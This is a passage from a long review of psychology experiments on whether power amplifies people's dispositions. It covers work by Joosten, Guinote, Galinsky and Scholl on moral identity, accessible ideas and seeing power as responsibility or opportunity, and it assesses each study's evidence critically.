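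Joosten and colleagues expected power to matter more for helping than for cheating. Organisations have formal penalties for cheating, whereas people who fail to help mostly face informal disapproval. The researchers therefore thought that people would need to feel powerful before they felt they could get away with not helping. They did not expect power to make people with a strong moral identity more helpful, because such people would already be helping routinely. They predicted that these people would help as much as usual, and that others would help less only if they were both powerful and depleted.

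In their laboratory experiment, 84 Belgian undergraduates filled in the moral identity questionnaire online a day before the session. At the session, half wrote about having power over someone and half about someone having power over them. All then clicked on every letter "e" in a text for five minutes, which set up a habit. Half continued the same task. The other half got a new rule that made them skip many of the e's, so they had to keep overriding the habit. Finally, the researchers said some PhD students needed volunteers for unpaid experiments lasting up to an hour, and asked how many minutes each participant would give. The average was 21 minutes, and 16 people offered nothing.

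As Joosten and colleagues predicted, the harder task significantly reduced helping only among students who had recalled having power and had a weaker moral identity. It had no significant effect on those who had recalled having power but had a stronger moral identity, or on students who had recalled being in someone else's power, whether their moral identity was weaker or stronger.

Joosten and colleagues compared depleted people with rested people. Testing the amplification claim requires comparing people who felt powerful with people who did not, and this difference can be calculated from the published estimates. The table shows the estimated effect of recalling power on the number of minutes offered, for people one standard deviation below and above the average moral identity.

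| Effect of recalling power on minutes offered | Weaker moral identity | Stronger moral identity |
|---|---|---|
| After the easy letter task | +13 | −6 |
| After the hard letter task | −23 | +13 |

A drop can be larger than the average offer because the statistical model allows values below zero. Only the 23-minute drop is clearly larger than chance would produce. The estimate for depleted students with a stronger moral identity suggests that power makes good people better, but it is too imprecise to rely on. The estimate in the top row is in the opposite direction from DeCelles's results, but it is also unreliable.

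Hirsh and colleagues thought that power and depletion would each loosen inhibitions, and they expected combinations of such conditions to have the strongest effects. The bottom row roughly fits this, since people who had both recalled power and done the hard task diverged most according to their moral identity. But if either condition were enough by itself to release people's dispositions, the top row, where students had recalled power but were not depleted, should also have shown some sign of it.

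"Weaker" is relative here. The average score for moral identity was 6.18 on a scale from 1 to 7, so a student one standard deviation below average still scored about 5.6. Such students generally agreed that being caring and fair was important to them, though less strongly than the others did. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about people who don't care about being moral.

It is also unclear how much the letter task drained participants' self-control. They rated the harder version as more difficult and more habit-breaking, which confirms only that it was more difficult. Psychologists have since disputed whether self-control runs down with use at all.

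### Helpful and unhelpful colleagues

Joosten and colleagues repeated the test in real workplaces. They recruited employees through a Dutch research panel and asked them how much say they had at work, how central morality was to them and how often they felt low on energy. A colleague of each employee then rated how helpful that employee was, for instance in settling in new staff. This meant employees could not inflate their own ratings, as the working adults in DeCelles's survey could have done. But only 94 of the 893 employees who completed the questionnaire found a colleague willing to take part, which left a smaller sample, perhaps of friendlier employees.

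The pattern was similar to the one in the laboratory. Among employees who felt powerful and had a weaker moral identity, those who were more depleted were rated as much less helpful. Depletion made no significant difference among employees who felt powerful and had a stronger moral identity. Among employees who felt less powerful, depletion did not reduce helpfulness, whether their moral identity was weaker or stronger. If anything, the more depleted employees in this group who had a strong moral identity were more helpful. Joosten and colleagues had not expected this result and advise treating it with caution.

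Neither of the two studies reproduced DeCelles's simpler crossover. Joosten and colleagues found no significant interaction between power and moral identity when they didn't consider depletion. Moral identity changed the effect of power only once depletion was included. There are many possible reasons, including that helping a stranger with an experiment is different from leaving points in a pool. Still, if people with a strong moral identity generally used power well, these studies should have shown some sign of it.

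In the workplace study, employees who felt more powerful also received somewhat better ratings from their colleagues (a correlation of 0.27) and had a stronger moral identity (0.30). This does not support the idea that powerful employees are generally less helpful, but it does not show that power improved them either. Helpful people may win more influence at work, or being listened to at work may make employees both more confident and more willing to help.

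### Reading other people's feelings

*Social Power Facilitates the Effect of Prosocial Orientation on Empathic Accuracy* (Côté, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) reports three studies of whether power makes people with a prosocial orientation, meaning a concern for others' welfare, better at judging emotions. Each study used a different form of power and a different measure of concern for others.

In one study, pairs of people talked face to face, and the researchers used respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the way the heart speeds up and slows down with breathing, as a physical indicator of prosocial orientation. This measure was more strongly associated with accurate judgements of emotion among people who generally felt powerful. In another study, the researchers induced a prosocial orientation in some participants and a feeling of power in some. The prosocial orientation made people better at judging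 a stranger's emotions only if they also felt powerful. In the last study, employees took a standard test of emotion reading. Those with a stronger prosocial orientation did better, and the relationship was stronger among those in high-power positions.

These results support the idea that dispositions matter more when people have power, but they do not establish that power made prosocial people better at reading emotions. Suppose that, without power, prosocial people and others both score 70 on a test of emotion reading. Power could raise the prosocial people to 80 and leave the others at 70, or it could leave the prosocial people at 70 and lower the others to 60. Either change would produce the pattern Côté and colleagues report, in which prosocial orientation is associated with accuracy only among the powerful.

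Reading emotions accurately is also a skill that people can use for many purposes. A manager who knows that a worker is anxious can reassure him or exploit his anxiety. Reassurance seems more likely, since Côté's more accurate participants were the prosocial ones, but a test of emotion reading doesn't measure how people use what they notice.

The researchers' best evidence about causes is the experiment in which they induced a prosocial orientation, but the concern for others it created was a temporary state, not a lasting disposition. The studies of bodily responses and of employees come closer to measuring lasting traits, but the researchers did not assign power at random in either. Employees who are kind and good at reading people may rise further than those who are merely kind, which would make the relationship between the two traits stronger at the top even if power had no effect on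 anyone.

Gordon and Chen (2013), in *Does Power Help or Hurt?*, studied a related ability in romantic couples, the readiness to see things from the partner's point of view. They found that power was associated with less of this readiness among people who were focused on themselves, but not among people who were focused on others. Joosten and colleagues found the same pattern for helping, and it is much less encouraging than the results of Chen and DeCelles.

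### The traits that help people gain power

Communal orientation and moral identity are convenient for experimenters because neither has an obvious connection with wanting power or being good at getting it. *Cheating at the Top*, a paper on dishonesty, points out that researchers have mostly studied dispositions of this kind and neglected those that help people attain power, such as dominance, the tendency to assert oneself and take control.

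Dominant people may not need power to bring out their character. They exercise influence even without formal authority, speak up more readily and interrupt others more often. If power works by removing the fear of speaking or acting freely, their behaviour should change less when they gain an official position, because they have less of that fear to begin with. The paper's subtitle makes the stronger claim that dominance as a trait explains dishonesty more consistently than power does.

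DeCelles and colleagues describe their survey as a study of people who felt powerful, while Smithsonian Magazine describes the same people as assertive. A person can feel powerful because she has authority or because she is confident and pushy by nature. If the survey mostly measured natural confidence and pushiness, it showed how two traits combine, and power itself may have played little part. The experiment with the shared pool avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to write about power.

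It also limits how far the experiments apply to people in office. Experimenters assign power at random, so they give it to many people who would never have sought it, including shy people who had rarely had an outlet for their kindness or selfishness. These people's behaviour should change most if power works by releasing existing traits. If most managers and politicians were already dominant before they were promoted, power would reveal less about them, and their earlier conduct would better predict their conduct in office.

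## The case that power strengthens whatever is on the holder's mind

Guinote argues that surroundings can affect powerful people more than they affect other people. According to her situated focus theory, power makes people rely more on accessible ideas, the ones that come to mind easily. Her argument conflicts with the view that power frees people to follow their own character, because in that case their surroundings should affect them less as they gain power.

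Some ideas come to mind easily for years because a person has used them often. A competitive man, for example, may see a contest in almost any meeting. Other ideas come to mind easily only for a short time, as when someone who has just watched a film about a swindler suspects a waiter of overcharging. Guinote treats character and surroundings as two sources of such ideas, while other researchers had often treated them as opposing forces.

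*Does Power Magnify the Expression of Dispositions?* (Guinote, Weick and Cai, 2012) explains why power might strengthen whatever is on the holder's mind. People with little power have to monitor many things at once. They look for more information and ruminate more, which makes it harder for any single idea to dominate their thinking. People with power have more control over what will happen, so they can trust their first thought. They may also feel more confident about acting on it.

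On this theory, powerful people still act in character most of the time, because habits come to mind every day while most cues soon fade. The theory also allows for corruption. Guinote notes that self-serving impulses are automatic and common, so self-interest will often be the first thing on a powerful person's mind. She cites a study in which high-ranking five-year-olds gave fewer stickers to a child in need than low-ranking ones did.

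### Impressions of strangers and choices of charity

In their first experiment, Guinote and colleagues asked 300 students to list the traits of people they knew, and noted which traits each student mentioned first and which they never mentioned. They invited 64 back. Those who readily thought of rudeness but not honesty, or the reverse, read about Donald, who had told a friend that the friend was quite smelly. The rest read about Robert, who accepts party invitations even from people he dislikes and so might seem either sociable or two-faced.

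Students who had imagined being a managing director judged a stranger more in line with their usual way of seeing people (6.22 on a 9-point scale) than students who had imagined being an employee (4.70). But half of the students had done a word-search puzzle containing words for the trait that did not usually occur to them, such as "sincere" and "trust". In that half, students who had imagined being a director scored 4.46 and those who had imagined being an employee scored 5.66, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

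The second experiment is the charity study that the Association for Psychological Science describes. Its 30 participants had listed charities two weeks earlier, and the researchers treated those near the top of each list as the easiest to call to mind. When the screen was blank, managers chose charities with an average rank of 2.82, compared with 5.45 for subordinates. When the screen showed a list of 13 well-known charities, the averages were 6.72 for managers and 5.59 for subordinates. Each group had only seven or eight people.

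Neither experiment shows much about good or bad character. A student who is quick to notice rudeness isn't necessarily rude, and the first charity that comes to mind may just be the one that advertises most.

### Five tokens

The third experiment bears much more directly on whether power corrupts, because it measured how selfish people were and then gave them a chance to be generous. Students filled in an online questionnaire that included 25 items about their social values, such as "I do not care if I hurt people on my way to success". Guinote and colleagues classed the 86 who took part in both sessions as pro-self or pro-social, depending on whether they scored above or below the average.

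A week later, the researchers described an invented plan to require all future students at the university to take part in psychology experiments. They told some students that their opinion would count for 60 per cent of the decision, and told the others that the university was interested in their opinions but would not act on them. On a scale from 1 to 9, students with power rated their control over the decision at 5 and those without power rated theirs at 3, so even the students with power felt only moderate control.

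In what looked like a separate study, everyone then unscrambled 30 sentences. Half the students got only neutral sentences. For the other half, ten of the sentences went against the student's disposition, so pro-self students read words about cooperation and pro-social students read words about competition.

Finally, each student received five tokens and decided how many to give to a partner, who supposedly faced the same choice. A token was worth 10 points to a student who kept it but 20 points to the partner. If both gave everything away, each would earn 100 points, compared with 50 if both kept everything. But whatever the partner did, a student earned more by giving less.

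The table shows the average number of tokens that students gave after the neutral sentences.

| | Pro-self students | Pro-social students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With power | 1.36 | 3.67 | 2.31 |
| Without power | 2.62 | 2.42 | −0.20 |

Without power, pro-social students gave slightly less than pro-self students, so the questionnaire did not predict who would be generous. With power, pro-social students gave almost three times as much as pro-self students.

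Power raised giving by 1.25 tokens in the pro-social group and lowered it by 1.26 in the pro-self group. If the two groups are weighted equally, average giving was about 2.5 tokens with or without power. In the equation, b1 is therefore close to zero and b3 is about 1.26. This almost exactly matches the amplification claim's prediction, including the improvement among kinder people that many other experiments failed to show. However, as in DeCelles's experiment with the shared pool, the groups did not differ without power, so there was no existing difference for power to enlarge.

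As with Chen's results, a loss of fear does not easily explain these numbers, because having a say in a plan for future students gave participants no more control over the tokens or the partner.

After the opposite words, the difference between powerful and powerless students disappeared. The equation needs two more terms to describe this result. Let the cue, C, be +1 for words about cooperation, −1 for words about competition and 0 for neutral words.

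B = b0 + b1P + b2D + b3(P×D) + b4C + b5(P×C)

Here b4 is how far a cue shifts giving among people without power, and b5 is how much power adds to that shift. Every student who received a cue got the one opposed to their disposition, so C was always −D. The gap between pro-social and pro-self students is 2(b2 + b3 − b4 − b5) with power and 2(b2 − b4) without it, so the two gaps differ by 2(b3 − b5). Guinote and colleagues found no difference, so b5 must be about as large as b3. On this reading, power strengthened the effect of a ten-sentence cue about as much as it strengthened the effect of a lasting disposition.

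Other readings are possible, because the students never received cues that matched their dispositions. Perhaps the opposite words merely confused the powerful students, so that they stopped acting on their dispositions without following the cue either. If power really strengthens cues, pro-social students who have power and read about cooperation should be the most generous of all. The sample was also small, with about 11 students for each combination of disposition, power and words, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. (Psychologists have also come to doubt that word puzzles influence behaviour as reliably as such studies suggest.)

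Guinote and colleagues had no control group, so the students told that their opinions would not count might have been suppressing their dispositions. *Power boosts reliance on preferred processing styles*, which reports three studies of how people handle information, does include one. People who usually relied on quick rules of thumb used stereotypes more when they had power, while people who usually thought things through used them less. Neither change appeared in the control or powerless groups, which suggests that power caused both.

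### When powerful people ignore their surroundings

Galinsky and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion four years earlier. They argued that power makes people less influenced by their surroundings, and tested this in tasks where surroundings usually have a strong effect.

In one experiment, 75 students recalled a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them, then drew a creature from another planet. Before drawing, some saw an example of a creature with huge wings. Among students who had recalled being powerless, 37 per cent of those who saw the example drew wings, compared with none of those who did not. Among students who had recalled having power, 11 per cent of those who saw the example drew wings, compared with 10 per cent of those who did not.

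Another experiment tested conformity by having students rate a dull sentence puzzle on a sheet where ten invented participants had already given it an average of 9.75 out of 11. Students who had recalled being powerless gave it 9.55, and students who had recalled nothing gave it 9.59. Those who had recalled having power gave it 8.68, close to the 8.56 from students who rated it on a blank sheet. In a follow-up without the invented ratings, powerful and powerless students liked the puzzle about equally, so power did not simply make people harder to please.

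The negotiation experiment is most relevant to Guinote's findings because it also classed people as pro-self or pro-social. The 72 participants prepared to buy a factory from a seller reputed to be either very competitive or very cooperative, then rated how much they trusted the seller and cared about building a relationship. The comparison group's ratings averaged 2.83 out of 7 for the competitive seller and 4.20 for the cooperative one. The seller's reputation made no significant difference to the ratings of people with power, whether they had recalled having it or expected to manage someone later in the session. Their own social values did predict their ratings, with pro-self people scoring about 0.8 points lower than pro-social people.

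Like everybody else, the powerful participants expected the seller with a competitive reputation to be more aggressive, but this expectation didn't affect how they planned to treat him.

In both laboratories, social values predicted what powerful people did when nothing in their surroundings encouraged different behavior. The results conflict on what happened when something did. A seller's reputation did not change powerful people's intentions, but ten sentences about cooperation or competition eliminated the effect of power in the token game.

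### Goals or accessible ideas

In earlier studies, powerful people had responded strongly to their surroundings, and Galinsky and colleagues proposed that goals explain the difference. They thought that powerful people respond to surroundings that give them a goal or help them reach one, but can ignore someone else's drawing or opinion, which does neither.

This explanation fits the token game, since words about competition might well make a student want to win. It fits the charity experiment less clearly, although a list does help people choose. It fits the case of Donald and his smelly friend least well, because the word "sincere" in a puzzle gives nobody an obvious goal, yet it seems to have changed how the imaginary directors judged Donald.

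Guinote and colleagues accept that being able to resist outside pressure helps powerful people act in character, but they argue that it isn't necessary, because greater reliance on accessible ideas is enough. The result with the winged creature seems at first to contradict this. Students had just seen the drawing, so wings should have been highly accessible, and powerful students should have drawn more of them.

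One possible answer is that the most accessible thing in the powerful students' minds was the task itself, which was to imagine a creature from a planet very different from Earth. This is plausible but circular unless researchers measure accessibility separately, for example by timing how quickly people recognise related words. Slabu and Guinote used such a test to show that words related to a current goal are more accessible to powerful people.

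Gervais and colleagues (2012), in *Power increases situated creativity*, came close to a direct test. They borrowed a task from Galinsky and colleagues, who had asked students to invent names for pastas, nuclear elements and painkillers after seeing examples with common endings, such as "plutonium" and "radium". In that earlier study, 40 per cent of the names from students primed with power avoided those endings, compared with 18 per cent in the control group. But every student had seen examples, so the students primed with power may just have been more inventive.

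Gervais and colleagues gave the task to 171 American students, only some of whom saw examples. Without examples, students who had recalled having power were more creative than the others. With examples, they were no more creative than students who had recalled being powerless, and the examples had reduced their creativity more than anyone else's. This contradicts Galinsky's result, perhaps because the instructions differed. Galinsky and colleagues told students not to copy any aspect of the examples, which gave them the goal of being different. Gervais and colleagues intended the examples as a subtle hint that ordinary names would suit the task.

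Another experiment by Gervais and colleagues is harder to explain by goals alone. Before inventing names, 360 online participants looked at large letters made of small ones. Some named the small letters, which made them concentrate on detail, while others named only the colour. Participants with power were more creative than the rest after naming colours but less creative after naming small letters. Nothing about the small letters suggested that the names they invented should be ordinary. The focus on detail seems to have carried over to the second task and done the most harm in people with power. This reversal is better evidence for Guinote's theory than the mere disappearance of a difference. But the effect was small, and her theory does not obviously explain why powerless participants became more creative after concentrating on detail.

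### An experiment that could decide between them

A decisive experiment could use the token game with the same questionnaire and randomly assign people to have power, lack it or receive no instructions about it. One group would get no cue. Another would see a sample form showing a choice that went against the participant's disposition, so a pro-self student might see that somebody had given all five tokens. A third would get an instruction to pursue an opposing goal, such as "try to make sure that your partner does well". The researchers would check beforehand that the form and the instruction brought giving or keeping to mind equally strongly.

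The accounts predict different gaps between pro-social and pro-self people who have power.

| Account | No cue | Sample form | Opposing goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lets people follow their character | Large | Large | Large |
| Only cues that affect goals matter (Galinsky) | Large | Large | Small |
| Any accessible idea matters (Guinote) | Large | Small | Small |

Adding cues that match people's dispositions would show whether power strengthens cues or conflicting cues just cause confusion. If power strengthens cues, matching cues should widen the gap between people with different dispositions more among the powerful than among everyone else.

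The spread of choices would be informative too. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* treats Guinote's theory as compatible with the model of Hirsh and colleagues, but the two differ on what happens when a habit and a cue conflict. Hirsh and colleagues think that power makes the weaker idea less noticeable, so each powerful person should fully follow either the habit or the cue. Guinote and colleagues suggest that the habit and the cue can cancel each other out, which would produce middling choices. A group in which half give five tokens and half give none can have the same average as a group in which everybody gives two or three, so the average alone might not show which prediction is right.

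### Choosing the person and choosing the surroundings

If Guinote is right, a person's character should be a fairly good guide to how she uses power on average over a year, because her habits are always with her. It will be a worse guide to any particular decision, which may depend on what she was doing an hour earlier. Guinote describes a study in which people thought about either a working day or a social day. Those with power then paid more attention to information that matched that kind of day, while the attention of powerless people depended less on which day they had thought about.

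Organisations supply such cues all the time. Guinote and Galinsky both cite an experiment by Overbeck and Park in which people played managers in simulated companies. Those whose company put people first paid more attention to their subordinates than those whose company put the product first. A kind manager may therefore make hard-hearted decisions in a firm that discusses only quarterly targets. Guinote told the Association for Psychological Science that "organizational culture and social norms have an incredible power to influence power-holders."

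In the equation, a cue shifts giving by b4 for someone without power and by b4 + b5 for someone with it. If b5 is positive, changing the culture around senior people should do more good than changing it around junior ones. These experiments mostly compared having some power with having little or none, so they don't settle whether the effect keeps growing as people gain more power.

Powerful people also choose many of their own surroundings, unlike laboratory participants, who read whatever the experimenter gives them. A chief executive picks her advisers and sets the agenda, and a vain one may choose advisers who flatter her. Guinote describes an experiment by Oc and colleagues in which participants divided resources with others over several rounds. Power made them more self-serving, but they divided resources more fairly when recipients gave them candid feedback and more selfishly when the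 feedback was compliant. Someone who can dismiss her critics therefore controls one of the cues that might have restrained her, so her character also affects her conduct through her choice of advisers.

Surroundings may also shape a person's character if they last long enough. Guinote and colleagues hold that dispositions come from repeated experience, so a goal that a job calls to mind every day for ten years could become as accessible as any trait the person brought to the job. An experiment with ten scrambled sentences is too short to test that.

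## The case that it matters whether power is understood as responsibility or opportunity

When a company promotes someone to manage a team, it can tell her that she is free to run things her way, or that the team depends on her. Her authority over pay and tasks is the same either way. The psychologists Kai Sassenberg, Annika Scholl, Naomi Ellemers and Daan Scheepers argue that how she uses it will depend on which message she hears, because people respond to what they think their power means as well as to how much they have.

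Scholl, Ellemers and colleagues use the term "construal of power" for how people understand the power they hold, and review their group's research on it in *Construal of power as opportunity or responsibility* (2022). People can see power as an opportunity, meaning freedom to "make things happen", or as a responsibility, meaning an obligation to "take care of things" that nobody else can. For example, a teacher may see grading as a chance to apply her own criteria or as part of her duty to get the class through the course. She may well see it both ways, but Scholl and colleagues expect one to dominate in any particular situation.

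The argument starts from the common finding that power helps people focus on their goals. A manager who sees power as an opportunity pursues a goal directly and may overlook the people it affects, while one who sees power as a responsibility also asks whether the goal is worth pursuing, what standards apply and who might suffer. The second manager should therefore be more cautious and often less selfish.

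Scholl and colleagues also think that people in Western countries usually see power as opportunity unless something prompts them to see it otherwise. If so, many experiments that seem to show what power does have really shown what power does when people see it as opportunity. The equation can express this with one new term. Let R be +1 for people who see power as responsibility and −1 for people who see it as opportunity. Leaving out dispositions and cues,

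B = b0 + b1P + b6(P×R)

Power changes giving by b1 + b6 tokens when people see it as a responsibility and by b1 − b6 tokens when they see it as an opportunity. Suppose b1 is 0 and b6 is 1. If an experimenter gives people power without explaining what it is for, and they all see it as an opportunity, she will find that power lowers giving by one token. She may conclude that power corrupts, although it would have raised giving by one token if she had described the role as a responsibility.

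### Older versions of the distinction

Psychologists had made similar distinctions before. McClelland and Winter distinguished people who want power for personal goals, such as having an impact on others, from people who want it for social goals. Torelli and Shavitt later distinguished personalised power, which people associate with their own status and advantage, from socialised power, which they associate with helping others.

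Scholl and colleagues say that their distinction between responsibility and opportunity is about how people understand power once they have it, whereas McClelland and Winter asked why people want it. How leaders understand their power doesn't determine who benefits from it. A leader who sees opportunity may use her freedom to help her team, and a leader who sees responsibility may hold on to resources to impress other leaders.

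This independence matters for the debate about corruption because, if seeing power as a responsibility simply meant wanting to help others, it would be no surprise that people who see it that way treat others better. The theory is more interesting than that only if researchers can separate this view of power from kindness, and their measures do so imperfectly.

### How researchers measure and change a construal

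*Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity* (De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues, 2017) asked leaders to complete sentences such as "I tend to see my power in terms of…" on a seven-point scale from "the opportunities to achieve certain goals" to "the responsibilities to achieve certain goals". On this scale, leaders can rate one view of power higher only by rating the other lower, although the theory treats the two as separate.

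A longer questionnaire, which Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues (2023) reproduce in *Construal of Power*, measures the views of power as responsibility and as opportunity separately. "I can follow my own ideas" is an opportunity item. The responsibility items include "I need to take care of others' needs" and one about concern for others' wellbeing. A kind person would agree with both of these, so a high responsibility score may reflect her disposition as much as her view of power.

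Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to think of power as an opportunity or a responsibility. In one method, every participant captains a two-person team and decides the team's answers and how to split a possible bonus of 25 euros. Some captains read that they have "the chance and the freedom to determine the final answer". Others read that they are responsible for the team's decisions, which have important consequences for their teammate.

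Sassenberg, Ellemers and Scheepers used a different method in 2012, asking participants to imagine leading the organising committee of a major sporting event and to judge 12 proposals, such as security checks that would reduce the risk of terrorism but disrupt the athletes' preparations. The opportunity group judged whether each proposal would help the event succeed, while the responsibility group judged whether it was ethically justified. But someone who has just answered 12 questions about ethics may behave well because ethics is on her mind, whatever she thinks about power. Guinote's theory, in which powerful people act on whatever comes easily to mind, would predict the same result.

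### Sharing money and taking risks

The studies most relevant to the claim that power corrupts are those in which powerful people could gain at someone else's expense. Scholl and colleagues describe three experiments by Scheepers and colleagues (2020), two of which included such a choice.

One was a bargaining game in which participants proposed how to divide some tokens with another person, who could refuse. After a refusal, participants with power still received 90 per cent of what they had assigned themselves, while those without power received nothing. Among participants with power, those who had judged proposals in the earlier sports task by their contribution to success kept more tokens than those who had judged them by their ethics. They also kept more than participants without power, but people without power had a selfish reason to make a decent offer, since a refusal would have left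 them with nothing.

The other was a dictator game with a larger sample. The researchers described dividing the tokens as either an "opportunity and freedom" or a "task and responsibility", and participants who read the opportunity description shared less. The wording doesn't mention ethics, but it may still create a demand effect, since people told that dividing the tokens is their responsibility can easily guess that they are supposed to be fair.

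De Cremer and Van Dijk found that leaders appointed by the experimenter kept more for themselves than leaders who thought their followers had elected them. When the researchers drew attention to responsibility, appointed leaders shared as much as elected ones.

These results suggest that b6 is positive, at least for sharing, but they don't show that b1 + b6 is. Scholl and colleagues report that opportunity made powerful people more selfish than people without power, but not that responsibility made them more generous than people without power. Responsibility may therefore prevent some of the harm power does without making people better.

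Risk-taking followed a similar pattern. Scheepers and colleagues asked managers to write about either the responsibilities or the opportunities of their jobs, then pump up balloons on a screen. The managers earned tokens for each pump but lost them if the balloon burst. Those who had written about responsibilities burst fewer balloons in the early rounds. In the experiment with the dictator game, participants who read about responsibility gambled about as much as people without power, and those who read about opportunity gambled more. However, these tasks measured caution, and a cautious manager can still be selfish.

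### Taking advice

Powerful people often ignore advice, and De Wit and colleagues tested whether this depends on whether people see their power as a responsibility or an opportunity. They surveyed 49 supervisors in Australia, Malaysia and Israel and asked 54 of their subordinates, rather than the supervisors, how readily the supervisors took advice.

Among supervisors who felt powerful, those who leaned towards seeing power as opportunity took less advice than those who leaned towards responsibility. Among supervisors who felt less powerful, how they saw power made no clear difference. Feeling powerful was associated with taking less advice only among supervisors who saw power as opportunity. This fits the theory well, but the analysis included nine control variables for only 49 supervisors, which makes the estimates fragile. De Wit and colleagues point out that self-interested people may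 both see power as opportunity and ignore advice. In that case, the survey result would reflect a disposition, as the amplification claim predicts.

Their second study reduced this problem by randomly assigning how participants were prompted to think about their power. They recruited 217 people with power at work, 126 in Chile and 91 in the Netherlands. Participants first estimated the cost of a luxury holiday, some office furniture and an American business degree. Each participant then wrote about a time when their power had felt like a responsibility, a time when it had given them opportunities, or their last working day. Finally, they saw estimates from supposed experts and could revise their own. In the third study, participants were team captains and received advice from a teammate who was secretly working for the researchers.

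Scholl and colleagues report that in both experiments, people in the responsibility group took more advice than people in the opportunity group. The comparison group behaved like the opportunity group, which supports the idea that people usually see power as an opportunity. Responsibility didn't affect people's confidence, though De Wit and colleagues had expected it to make them less sure of themselves. In the third study, people in the responsibility group seemed to take more advice because they valued it more.

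These experiments measured behaviour, but accepting an expert's estimate of what a holiday costs doesn't help anyone else. Listening to a teammate is closer to treating someone well, although captains also had a selfish reason to listen, because the best team won the bonus.

### The burden of responsibility

If people use power better when they see it as responsibility, it matters whether they still want it when they see it that way. Sassenberg and colleagues tested this in four experiments in 2012. After the sports task, participants rated how attractive it would be to belong to a powerful group, and a word-recognition task measured their attitudes indirectly. Power was less attractive to people who had considered it as responsibility than to those who had considered it as opportunity, especially if they were striving for self-fulfilment, although both groups felt equally powerful. An advertisement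 for a powerful job may therefore attract different people if it stresses duty rather than freedom.

*The Burden of Power* (Scholl, De Wit and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who already have power also find it more stressful when they see it as a responsibility than when they see it as an opportunity. The study used a theory that people who face a test or a speech weigh its demands against their ability to cope. Those who feel able to cope are in a state of challenge, and those who don't are in a state of threat. During challenge, the heart pumps more blood and the blood vessels relax, whereas during threat the vessels tighten and the heart's output stays about the same or falls slightly.

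In the first two of four experiments, participants rated their own feelings. In the last two, the researchers combined the heart's output and the resistance of the blood vessels into one index. Higher numbers in the table mean more challenge relative to threat. The scales differ, so only numbers in the same row can be compared.

| People and task | Power as opportunity | Power as responsibility | Comparison group |
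|---|---|---|---|
| 304 online participants, about to make investments | 0.88 | 0.28 | – |
| 135 students, about to take an intelligence test | 2.79 | 1.33 | 1.43 (little power) |
| 81 students, giving a speech about a memory | 0.51 | −0.18 | −0.27 (little power) |
| 54 students, giving a speech about their estimates | 0.52 | −0.71 | 0.16 (power, no construal suggested) |

People who saw power as responsibility felt or showed less challenge in every experiment. In the second and third, they resembled people with little power. They did not feel less powerful, though. Before the intelligence test, the responsibility group rated their power at 6.02 out of 7 and the opportunity group at 6.26, a difference that could easily be chance.

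Some of the individual results are weak. In the investment experiment, the difference between the two groups of managers fell just short of statistical significance. Participants assigned the role of assistant showed the opposite pattern, with more challenge under responsibility (0.97) than under opportunity (0.26). In the experiment with the memory, the combined index also narrowly missed significance. The last experiment had only 13 people in its comparison group. When the researchers pooled their results, they found small to moderate effects, except on blood vessel resistance, where the effect was uncertain.

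The instructions for the speech about a memory had another problem. The opportunity group recalled a time when they had power and were independent of others, while the responsibility group recalled a time when they had affected someone's wellbeing. Some of the difference in stress may therefore have come from recalling a more worrying event. Scholl and colleagues noticed the problem afterwards and now recommend different wording.

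Still, the results suggest a weakness in relying on responsibility to restrain powerful people. A manager who finds it unpleasant to keep thinking about everyone who depends on her has a reason to stop. Scholl and colleagues add that a leader who keeps weighing everybody's interests may act too slowly and frustrate her followers. A sense of responsibility may therefore be harder to maintain over years in a demanding job than during an hour in a laboratory.

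### Feeling responsible for someone

In *A matter of focus*, Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether a simple writing task, done before people receive power, makes them feel more responsible when they have it. Students wrote about something good that had happened either to themselves or to someone else they knew, then took on an unrelated powerful role and rated how responsible they felt in it.

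In the first experiment, 76 students imagined organising a sporting event. Those who had written about someone else rated their responsibility at 6.99 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.36 for those who had written about themselves. The writing exercise did not clearly change how much opportunity they saw in the role. In the second experiment, 85 students imagined being managers or assistants. Managers who had written about someone else again felt more responsible than those who had written about themselves (6.57 compared with 5.95), although the difference just missed statistical significance. The exercise made no clear difference to assistants.

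In the third experiment, 89 participants judged product names in a contest, and some learned that their judgement would count for half of the result. Among these powerful participants, felt responsibility averaged 5.42 for those who had written about someone else, 4.01 for those who had written about themselves, and 4.18 for those who had imagined themselves in the other person's place. Scholl and colleagues suggest that imagining oneself in another's place turns attention back to oneself, but the groups were small, and the difference between 4.18 and 5.42 could be due to chance.

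None of the three experiments measured how participants treated anyone. The second did ask managers how far they saw their assistant as a means to their own ends. Those who had written about someone else were no less likely to see the assistant that way, and they felt no closer to the assistant. Someone can therefore feel more responsible for a subordinate without being less likely to see that person as a means to an end.

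Scholl and colleagues found something similar when they studied how strongly leaders identified with their organisation, meaning how much they valued belonging to it. Among leaders who identified strongly, those who felt more powerful also felt more responsible for others. Among leaders who identified weakly, those who felt more powerful felt less responsible and were more favourable towards using power for their own ends. Attitudes to misusing power are closer to conduct than feelings of responsibility are, but they don't show how leaders actually behave.

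To test the direction of causation, the researchers asked participants to remember something that had made them either happy or angry to belong to their generation. Participants then imagined running an art gallery exhibition with another young person, either as manager or as assistant. Managers felt more responsible than assistants, and the difference was larger after a happy memory. However, anger can make people less caring in general, so the memories may have changed more than how strongly participants identified with their generation.

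Physical distance may matter too. In two further experiments, managers who expected to meet their assistant in person felt more responsible than those who expected to deal with him only by phone or email. A chief executive who rarely sees her staff may therefore feel less responsible for them than a supervisor who works beside them, even though her decisions affect many more people.

### Where a construal comes from

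Lasting values probably help determine whether people see power as responsibility or opportunity. In Chen's experiments, power seemed to make people with a communal orientation think of responsibility. If values generally work this way, then how people understand power explains how it amplifies their dispositions, and the two positions don't conflict.

Culture probably also influences how people understand power. In a study that Scholl and colleagues cite, participants from Western cultures associated the word "power" more quickly with entitlement, while those from Eastern cultures associated it more quickly with responsibility. Views also differed within one country in an unpublished survey of about 140 German students. Students with more individualist values saw more opportunity in a powerful role (a correlation of 0.31) but no more responsibility. Those with more collectivist values saw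 more responsibility (0.28) and more opportunity (0.24), which supports treating the two construals as separate.

Having power could also change what people think power is for. If it made them see power as opportunity, that would help explain how power could corrupt anyone. *Power shapes power construal* (2024), by psychologists at Tsinghua University, reports three studies of this question with 895 American participants, who described a situation in which they were or would be powerful or powerless.

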